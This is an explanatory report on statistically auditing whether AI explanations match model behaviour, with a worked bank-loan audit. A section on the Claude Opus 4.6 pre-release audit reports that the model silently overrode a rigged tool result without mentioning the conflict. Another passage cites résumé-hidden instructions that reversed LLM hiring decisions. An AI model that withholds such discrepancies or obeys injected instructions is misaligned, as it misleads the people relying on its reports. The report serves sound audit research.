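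Checking the data repeatedly can greatly increase the false positive rate. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of an effect that didn't exist. When a researcher checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, 37.6% of the studies reported an effect, instead of the intended 5%. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) found in a different simulation that repeated checking raised the false positive rate from 2.5% to 16.4%.

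The simplest solution is to divide the 5% chance of error among all possible checks. Asiaee allots 6δ/(π²n²) to the check after trial n, and these amounts add up to δ, the full 5%. The resulting interval is valid after every trial, but it is wider. After 738 trials it extends about 0.11 on each side instead of 0.05, and it takes 4,172 trials to narrow to 0.05. An auditor who wants only one early look can plan it in advance and set a stricter threshold for it, which requires far fewer extra trials.

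### The betting method

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) presents a more efficient interval that also remains valid at every check. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out a failure rate of 10%. She starts with £1 and bets that the explanation will pass each trial. Her money grows by 5% after a pass and shrinks by 45% after a failure. If the true failure rate were 10%, the bets would be fair, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. In a fair game, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often she checks. If she reaches £20, she can therefore rule out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence. She plays a similar game against every other possible rate, and the interval contains the rates she hasn't ruled out.

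If the explanation never fails, her £1 grows past £20 after 62 trials. Asiaee's version adjusts the bet sizes as results come in. It took 64 trials to certify at least 90% fidelity for a network with no units removed, compared with 889 for the simple interval.

Asiaee reports that betting reduced the number of trials by a factor of 10 to 30 across the experiments. This is mainly because Hoeffding's method assumes the scores have the largest possible variance, 1/4, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains. An explanation that fails 1% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, and betting uses this lower variance to reach a verdict in fewer trials.

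But the comparison is with the simple interval that is valid at every check, which is very wide. An auditor who committed in advance to exactly 29 trials and saw no failures could also rule out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. Betting takes roughly twice as many trials in this case, which seems reasonable given that it lets the auditor stop at any time.

### What the experiments certified

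Asiaee certifies a fidelity of 90% when the lower end of the interval reaches 90%. With a 10% chance of swapping each unit, three of the simplified MNIST networks with 256 units met this standard:

| Simplified network | Estimated fidelity | Trials with simple interval | Trials with betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the most variable units | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merges units using fitted formulas | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
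| Keeps units chosen at random | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

A randomly chosen half of the units passed, so a certificate of 90% fidelity isn't evidence that a method chose the right units. When the chance of swapping was 50%, none of the simplified networks passed.

Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the name task in GPT-2. Patching these circuits recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the model's behaviour on average. Betting certified 90% recovery for every circuit within 118 trials, and 95% within 1,545. The three-head circuit did almost as well as the largest one, probably because its heads act late in the model and carry the results of earlier components. A circuit can therefore have high certified recovery without including every important step.

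The recovery scores also had to be between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counted anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the published name circuit's score, originally 87%, could rise above 100% or fall below 0% when the rest of the model was ablated in other ways. Scores outside that range are a useful warning, and limiting the range hides them. Asiaee acknowledges that certifying a score doesn't establish that it measures the right thing.

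### Searching for failures without biasing the average

An auditor who finds a few failures will want to test more cases like them. If she then takes an ordinary average, it will include too many failures. Asiaee's solution is to draw some interventions from the declared distribution and the rest from a search for failures, then weight the results:

q = (1 − α)Π + αs

w = Π / q

Π is an intervention's declared probability, s is its probability in the search, and α is the share of trials given to the search. Then q is the actual probability of drawing the intervention, and w is the weight its result receives.

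Suppose the auditor declares that 90% of interventions change the income and 10% change the postcode. The explanation never fails on the first kind and fails half the time on the second, so its true failure rate is 5%. She gives half the trials to a search that changes only postcodes. In 1,000 trials, she can expect these results:

| | Change income | Change postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Declared probability, Π | 0.90 | 0.10 |
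| Search probability, s | 0 | 1 |
| Actual probability, q | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Weight, w | 2 | 0.18 |
| Trials | 450 | 550 |
| Failures | 0 | 275 |

The unweighted failure rate is 27.5%. The weighted rate is 275 × 0.1818 / 1,000, or 5%, which is correct. She now has 275 failures to study, whereas ordinary sampling would have found about 50. She can keep changing the search as she learns more, as long as she chooses the rule for each trial before seeing its result.

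If a share α of the trials goes to the search, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), and the simple interval widens by that factor. Its width doubles when half the trials go to the search and grows by 43% when 30% do.

Searching for failures generally slowed certification in Asiaee's tests. For one network with a fidelity of about 92%, certifying 90% took a median of 3,800 trials with a search that learned from past failures and 1,217 without a search. The paper concludes that this kind of search helps to find failures, but the evidence is weak. In the relevant test, showing that a poor explanation's fidelity was below 70% took a median of 118 trials with the search and 88 with ordinary sampling. About 45% of the trials in that test were failures, so there was little need to search for them. A fairer test would use an explanation that rarely fails.

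### Why an average doesn't cover the worst case

Even if a failure rate of 5% is estimated perfectly, it could mean that every explanation is wrong for a group that makes up 5% of applications. Rare failures may not appear in the test sample at all. If one trial in 1,000 fails, there is a 48% chance that 738 random trials will include no failures.

The auditor can estimate fidelity separately for each group she names in advance if she runs enough trials on each. She needs a stress test to find failures in groups she hasn't thought of. She should report those failures individually, since a weighted average could make a serious one look negligible.

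### Testing many explanations

Testing many explanations raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking one result many times does. Patra and Jha calculate that 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If an auditor calculated a 95% interval for each one, about seven intervals could miss the true value, and the head with the most impressive result might be among those affected.

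The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. With 144 heads, δ becomes 0.05/144, and Hoeffding's formula requires 1,732 trials per head for the same margin of 0.05. The chance that all 144 intervals are right is then at least 95%. Asiaee suggests reporting these corrected intervals next to the uncorrected estimates. Another option is to stop testing clearly inferior candidates early.

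A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times the chosen limit, divided by the number of tests. It accepts the results with p-values up to and including that one. Basu and Chakraborty use this method with a limit of 10% when they evaluate many examples. Their comparison with 50 random sets can't give a p-value below 1/51, so with 500 examples, at least 99 must pass for any to pass. An auditor who expects only a few explanations to be good would need more random sets.

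The standard method also assumes the tests are independent or positively related, which may not be true for components of one network. Patra and Jha describe a betting-based version that allows any relationship between the tests. Even after correction, the best-looking result is probably an overestimate, so the auditor should measure it again on held-out data.

### Faults in the audit itself

Margins of error cover only the chance variation between trials, so collecting more responses would not settle a disagreement over how to classify them. For a random sample as large as the one in Young's hint study, Hoeffding's margin would be 1.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the largest gap between the three classifiers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that the choice of classifier also moved one Qwen model from first to seventh out of 12.

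*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes how faults in the researchers' own code produced believable but wrong results. The researchers audited five safety benchmarks on two language models by editing the questions and checking whether the scores changed only when they should. They don't claim that their findings apply to other kinds of audit, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation.

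| Fault | What happened | Possible equivalent in an explanation audit |
|---|---|---|
| The change has no effect on the tested input | A change to the answer labels never reached the prompts used for scoring on two benchmarks | The code patches a copy of an activation that the model doesn't use, so the component looks irrelevant |
| The code misreads answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | A keyword search misses a hint that the model describes in other words |
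| The scoring is wrong | A fairness score of 99% actually recorded a strong preference for stereotypes | A reversed sign makes damage look like recovery |
| The margin of error ignores pairing | The code resampled original and edited questions separately | The auditor tests two explanations on the same applications but analyses them as separate samples |
| The measure doesn't suit the test | A measure that rewards changed answers gave a low score where a fair model shouldn't change its answer | A test expects the output to change when the explanation implies that it won't |

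The first three equivalents seem especially likely, because explanation audits also depend on code that makes a change, reads an output and turns it into a score. The evidence for the pairing fault is the weakest, because it comes from a model that Li and colleagues dropped, and because they have no direct comparison of results before and after the repair.

Repairs can also create faults. While fixing the first problem, the researchers introduced code that looked only at the 50 most likely next tokens. The two tokens it needed were usually not among them, so the measured effect of some edits was exactly zero. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the raw probabilities. After all the repairs, seven of the ten verdicts had changed.

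Li and colleagues propose six checks for such an audit. None of their ten results counts as confirmed, and none could have been, because they hadn't fully implemented the checks. The two results that came closest, both on the TruthfulQA benchmark, may have another fault. The edits that should reverse the right answer changed the score by exactly 1.000 in both models, so every question switched between right and wrong after every such edit. Models are rarely that consistent. The same pattern would appear if the code reversed the answer key while the models kept giving the same answers. An earlier version of the code did this, and the researchers say they replaced it.

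One of Asiaee's results also deserves a check. After a method called hard pruning removed a quarter of the units in the MNIST network, the simplified version matched the original only 10.1% of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would give. With a random quarter removed instead, it matched 98.8% of the time. Hard pruning may choose units very badly, but a coding fault seems at least as likely, and the confidence interval would be the same in either case.

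Some checks take little effort. Before running 738 trials, an auditor can confirm that each change alters what the model actually processes, that patching nothing gives a recovery of 0, and that patching everything gives 1. She can also read a sample of raw outputs beside their scores. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a record of every fault found, including the wrong result it produced and how much the repair changed that result.

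## How do the audits fit into a trustworthiness assessment?

A trustworthiness assessment helps people decide whether they can rely on a system for a particular purpose. It covers accuracy, security and fairness as well as explanations. The explanation audit tests only whether people can use an explanation as evidence about the model. A faithful explanation can still count against the system, as the postcode explanation does for the bank's model.

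### The sequence and its vetoes

An audit has ten steps. A bad result at any of them rules something out, and good results at other steps can't reverse it.

| Step | What the auditor does | What a bad result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its use | Writes down what the explanation implies, who will act on it and what scores it needs | The whole audit, if no result could count against the claim |
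| 2. Fix the access level | Records whether she can only submit inputs or can also change activations | Claims she can't test with that access |
| 3. Freeze the explanation | Saves the explanation, the model version and all settings | Results from before any later change |
| 4. Run controls | Tries her tests on cases with known answers | Any test that gets them wrong |
| 5. Run held-out interventions | Makes changes that nobody used to build the explanation | The claim that the explanation is faithful |
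| 6. Stress-test | Searches for the worst failures | Use in the conditions where it fails |
| 7. Study users | Measures what readers conclude and decide | Use by that audience |
| 8. Report | Publishes the scores, their limits and any faults in the audit | Conclusions broader than the tests |
| 9. Decide | Compares the results with the scores set in step 1 | The proposed use |
| 10. Repeat | Tests again after the system changes | The old verdict |

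The auditor sets the required scores in step 1 so that she can't later pick a threshold that the explanation happens to pass. The required scores should depend on how the explanation will be used. An engineer looking for bugs can tolerate explanations that are wrong one time in five, since she will check each lead. A rejected applicant who gets the explanation in a letter can't check it, so the required scores should be higher for that use.

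The auditor runs controls before the real tests to catch faulty tests before anyone has a stake in their results. The user study comes after the interventions because the auditor then knows which explanations are wrong and can include some to see whether readers notice.

If an explanation is faithful but loan officers can't follow it, rewording it can lift the veto, though the auditor then has to start again from step 3. Rewording doesn't help when the interventions contradict the explanation.

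### Should an auditor merge the two scores?

The medical study *LExT* combines plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F) into a single trustworthiness score:

T = (P + F) / 2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F))

This is the average of the two scores minus a penalty that grows with the square of their difference. It simplifies to the harmonic mean, 2PF / (P + F), which is always closer to the lower score.

| Plausibility | Fidelity | Average | Penalty | Merged score |
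|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The top row is a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model, and the next is an accurate one that nobody believes. They have the same average, and they get the same penalty because squaring removes the sign (0.6² and (−0.6)² are both 0.36). The formula is designed to treat the two cases alike, but the bank should discard the convincing explanation and reword the accurate one.

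Merging the fidelity and plausibility scores has some advantages. A hospital comparing six models may want one number for each. The harmonic mean is a better choice than a plain average, which would be the same for scores of 0.9 and 0.3 as for two scores of 0.6. The harmonic mean is lower when the two scores are unequal, and it is zero if either score is zero.

*LExT* also publishes the separate scores, which are more informative than the merged score. On questions about pain treatment, a medical version of Llama 3 scored 0.77 for plausibility and 0.32 for faithfulness, with a merged score of 0.45. Plausibility was higher than faithfulness for all six models on both datasets, which is the more dangerous imbalance. Plausibility varied little, from 0.63 to 0.79, and the merged scores ranked the models in almost the same order as faithfulness alone.

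The component scores also show problems that can't be seen in the total. Half of the plausibility score measures consistency across repeated or reworded questions, and every model scored at least 0.96 on this half. The other half measures similarity to an expert's explanation. No reader judged whether the explanations were convincing. The faithfulness score should average three tests, but in 11 of the 12 published results it matches the average of only two.

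El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, keep their findings separate. They audited explanations of systems that flag suspicious network traffic, and reported a profile with six parts:

- how well the attribution matches the model's behaviour
- whether repeated runs give the same explanation
- whether the explanation survives an attack on the input
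- whether different methods agree
- whether the top-ranked features are enough for good predictions
- how long the explanation takes to compute

They call the profile "intentionally noncompensatory", meaning that a strength in one part can't make up for a weakness in another. Their results support this choice. LIME gave perfectly repeatable explanations in six of 12 settings. When the researchers changed how LIME creates artificial traffic records so that the records obeyed network rules, the average overlap between runs in those six settings fell to 0.575. In the tests on neural networks, LIME's average match with the model also fell, from 0.28 to −0.07. A merged score would have let the perfect repeatability offset the poor match.

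The profile's weakness is that it doesn't lead to a decision. El-Mahmoud and colleagues ask for adequate evidence on every dimension that matters for the intended use but don't say how much is adequate. All six parts are also technical, and the researchers leave the effects on security analysts to later human studies.

An auditor can solve both problems by adding plausibility to the profile and setting a minimum for each score in step 1. This gives a clear verdict and shows what caused it. A merged score is still useful for a first ranking of many models if its components appear beside it.

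### What applied audits have checked

Real audits rarely include all ten steps, and several check whether a text matches some other description of the decision rather than the model itself. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system in which a small language model turns SHAP and LIME scores into a short explanation for a loan officer. Their audit makes three checks on the text:

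- **Membership.** The language model received every feature that the text names.
- **Direction.** The text correctly states whether each feature raised or lowered the risk.
- **Coverage.** The text mentions the feature with the largest effect.

The case they publish fails all three. An applicant aged 34 with an income of $92,000 asks to borrow $92,000 for a venture, and the system predicts a 94% chance of default. The text attributes the high risk to the applicant's age, income and venture, although the scores show that each lowered it. Age wasn't among the main features the language model received, and the text omits the loan size, which had by far the largest effect.

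Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one case can't show how often this happens. It does show that careful instructions aren't enough, since they had told the language model to translate the scores without drawing its own conclusions. They recommend checking every text and using a fixed template when a check fails.

A text could pass all three checks and still be wrong about the model if the attribution scores are wrong. In this system, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Even accurate scores can mislead. A record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 features, but past defaults also affect the loan grade, which ranked second. An explanation that left out past defaults could describe the model correctly and still hide a reason for the decision.

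In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) tested some claims on the model itself. The model predicts whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records, hid up to four kinds of expensive data, such as brain scans, and had language models explain the predictions. Kamalov then restored the data to see whether the predictions changed.

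Kamalov scored the attributions and the texts separately, and both had faults. Depending on how the predictive model filled in missing values, 12% to 23% of the attribution went to data it had never received. When the texts stated whether a missing test would change the prediction, they were right only 27% to 41% of the time. Checking these claims against the predictive model and correcting the texts raised accuracy to 69% for open-weight language models and 99.9% for a proprietary one.

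The same process didn't improve claims about direction, because the automatic checker missed most of the errors. Pratama and Tseng's direction check may therefore be harder to automate than they suggest.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) uses "fidelity" in a weaker sense. It tested whether language models' assessments of job applicants stayed consistent with the résumé and the screening rules when someone tried to manipulate the decision, for example with instructions hidden in the résumé. In all 93 cases where the manipulation reversed the decision, the assessment had a new fault. That is almost inevitable, because a reversed decision on the same qualifications will usually contradict either the résumé or the stated reasons. When the decision stayed the same, only 8 of 2,098 assessments had a new fault, but a check of decisions alone would have missed those eight.

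Roy and colleagues say that their audit doesn't establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of her university but cites a missing qualification that she really does lack. The explanation would still pass the audit, because it is consistent with her résumé. Anyone who reads "fidelity" in an audit report therefore needs to know whether the auditor meant consistency with the input or with the model's internal computation.

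### Claude Opus 4.6 before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable descriptions, while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two investigations.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated answers. These examples strongly support the hypothesis, but only retraining without them would show that they caused the behaviour.

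In the other investigation, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only as the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive, but the graph doesn't test that conclusion about intent.

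In both cases, investigators took hypotheses from the descriptions and tested them with other methods. The autoencoders therefore belong before step 1 of the sequence, where they help an auditor decide which claims to test. Neither investigation was a fidelity audit of the descriptions.

### Who runs the audit, and what can they see?

Anthropic's researchers audited their own company's model with tools made from copies of it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence in three respects, including the principal (whoever controls the auditor) and the substrate (the technical components that a system depends on).

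| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The auditor's AI uses the same model and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes |
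| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks on separate data | Records from a secure environment that also prevents earlier fabrication |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if she uses the audited company's model to review the system's own account. If a company won't disclose what its system is made of, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. A named person has to sign the opinion, even if AI systems gathered the evidence.

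On this scale, the Opus 4.6 investigations would score at most 1 for principal and 0 for substrate. Finding the faulty training data is valuable partly because anyone with access can inspect the data without relying on a copy of Claude.

Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scheme for AI agents, and say a simple classifier that scores applications for a human needs only a conventional audit. But the substrate grade also matters for explanation audits that use language models as observers or judges. If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.10, that is 1% for independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges, from seven model families, that gave only about as much information as two independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, which raises the chance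 that both reviewers miss the fault to nearly 5%. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little. A simple script that compares decisions before and after a change would help more, because it doesn't share their blind spots.

The overall grade can hide as much as a merged score does. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, which use assumed probabilities, not measurements, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 detects and reports 51.6% of faults of the type it handles worst. An outside firm with grades of 2, 2 and 2 detects and reports only 45.8%, despite its higher overall grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades.

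The access level, which determines how much the auditor can examine, is separate from the evidence grade, which concerns whether someone could have altered a record. Complete access to a model's internals is of limited use if the company could have supplied a different model, and so are secure records that cover only some of the decisions.

### Do laws or standards require a fidelity test?

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats credit scoring as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article prescribes a fidelity test, but one could argue that a false explanation isn't meaningful, in which case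 a fidelity test would be useful evidence of compliance.

The dates changed in 2026. An amendment took effect on 27 July, and according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), its delays cover systems for credit assessment and employment. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives these dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13:

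| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in Chapter IX, which the Council's explanation of the delay doesn't mention, so it may have applied from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027.

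Outside review isn't compulsory for credit scoring either. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 43 requires developers of most Annex III systems to check their own compliance and to repeat the check after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes the developer planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. An explanation audit needs a stricter rule, because a planned update can still change the reasons for a decision. Roy and colleagues recommend reassessing a hiring system after changes to its model, prompts, interface, screening rules or permissions, and the same list would suit a lender.

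The American standards agency NIST comes closer to separating the two properties. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has one principle that explanations should be meaningful to their audience and another that they should accurately reflect how the system produced its output. The principles are voluntary and don't prescribe a particular test. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but it doesn't require a fidelity test of any explanation. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it covers the certifiers' impartiality but not shared AI components or the integrity of evidence.

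### The finished loan audit

The refused applicant's case now has enough detail for a one-page record. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the explanation gives income as the main reason for a refusal, a higher income would lead to approval |
| Use | Loan officers read it before confirming a refusal; applicants receive it in a letter |
| Required scores | Fidelity of at least 90%; officers confirm no more wrong refusals with the explanation than without it |
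| Access | The auditor can submit applications and read decisions, but can't see activations |
| Frozen items | Model version 4.2, its prompt, the application form and all saved explanations |
| Controls | Raising income reversed 96% of refusals in a copy trained to use income, 2% in a copy trained to use postcode and 5% in a copy with random weights |
| Irrelevant changes | A new phone number changed 4 of 738 decisions; running the same application again changed 3 |
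| Income test | With the income of a randomly chosen approved applicant, 96 of 738 refusals became approvals: 13%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 18% |
| Postcode test | With the postcode of a randomly chosen approved applicant, 620 of the same 738 became approvals: 84%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 89% |
| This applicant | Refused with all 20 higher incomes; approved with all 20 richer postcodes |
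| Stress test | In the poorest tenth of postcodes, raising income reversed none of 150 refusals |
| Plausibility | The 20 officers who saw the explanation rated it 4.4 out of 5 on average |
| Effect on decisions | Officers confirmed 81% of wrong refusals with the explanation and 62% without it; for right refusals, the figures were 88% and 86% |
| Applicants' understanding | 46 of 50 said that a higher income would have led to approval |
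| Independence | Principal 2, substrate 2, evidence 1: the bank paid an outside firm, which used its own scripts but relied on the bank's logs |
| Fault in the audit | The first run changed annual income but not the monthly figure that the model also reads. Correcting this raised the income result from 2% to 13%, and the auditor repeated every test |

The bank must not use this explanation with loan officers or applicants. The claim needed a fidelity of 90%, and the top of the interval is only 18%. The controls show that the test can detect when a model relies on income, so a weak test is unlikely to explain the low score. Income may have mattered in some of the 96 reversed refusals, but an officer reading the explanation couldn't tell which ones.

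The high plausibility rating makes the decision easier, because officers believed the explanation and confirmed more wrong refusals after reading it. It barely changed how they handled correct refusals. Most applicants understood the explanation, so it misled them too.

The auditor recommends that staff review the affected refusals without the explanation, starting with the poorest postcodes, and that the bank's lawyers examine the model's use of postcode. She doesn't approve "postcode" as a replacement explanation, because swapping the postcode left 16% of refusals in place, so other factors also matter. A new explanation needs its own claim and its own held-out applications to test it on. Her findings apply only to version 4.2 and this loan product. The bank has to repeat the audit if it changes the model, the prompt, the form or its lending rules.
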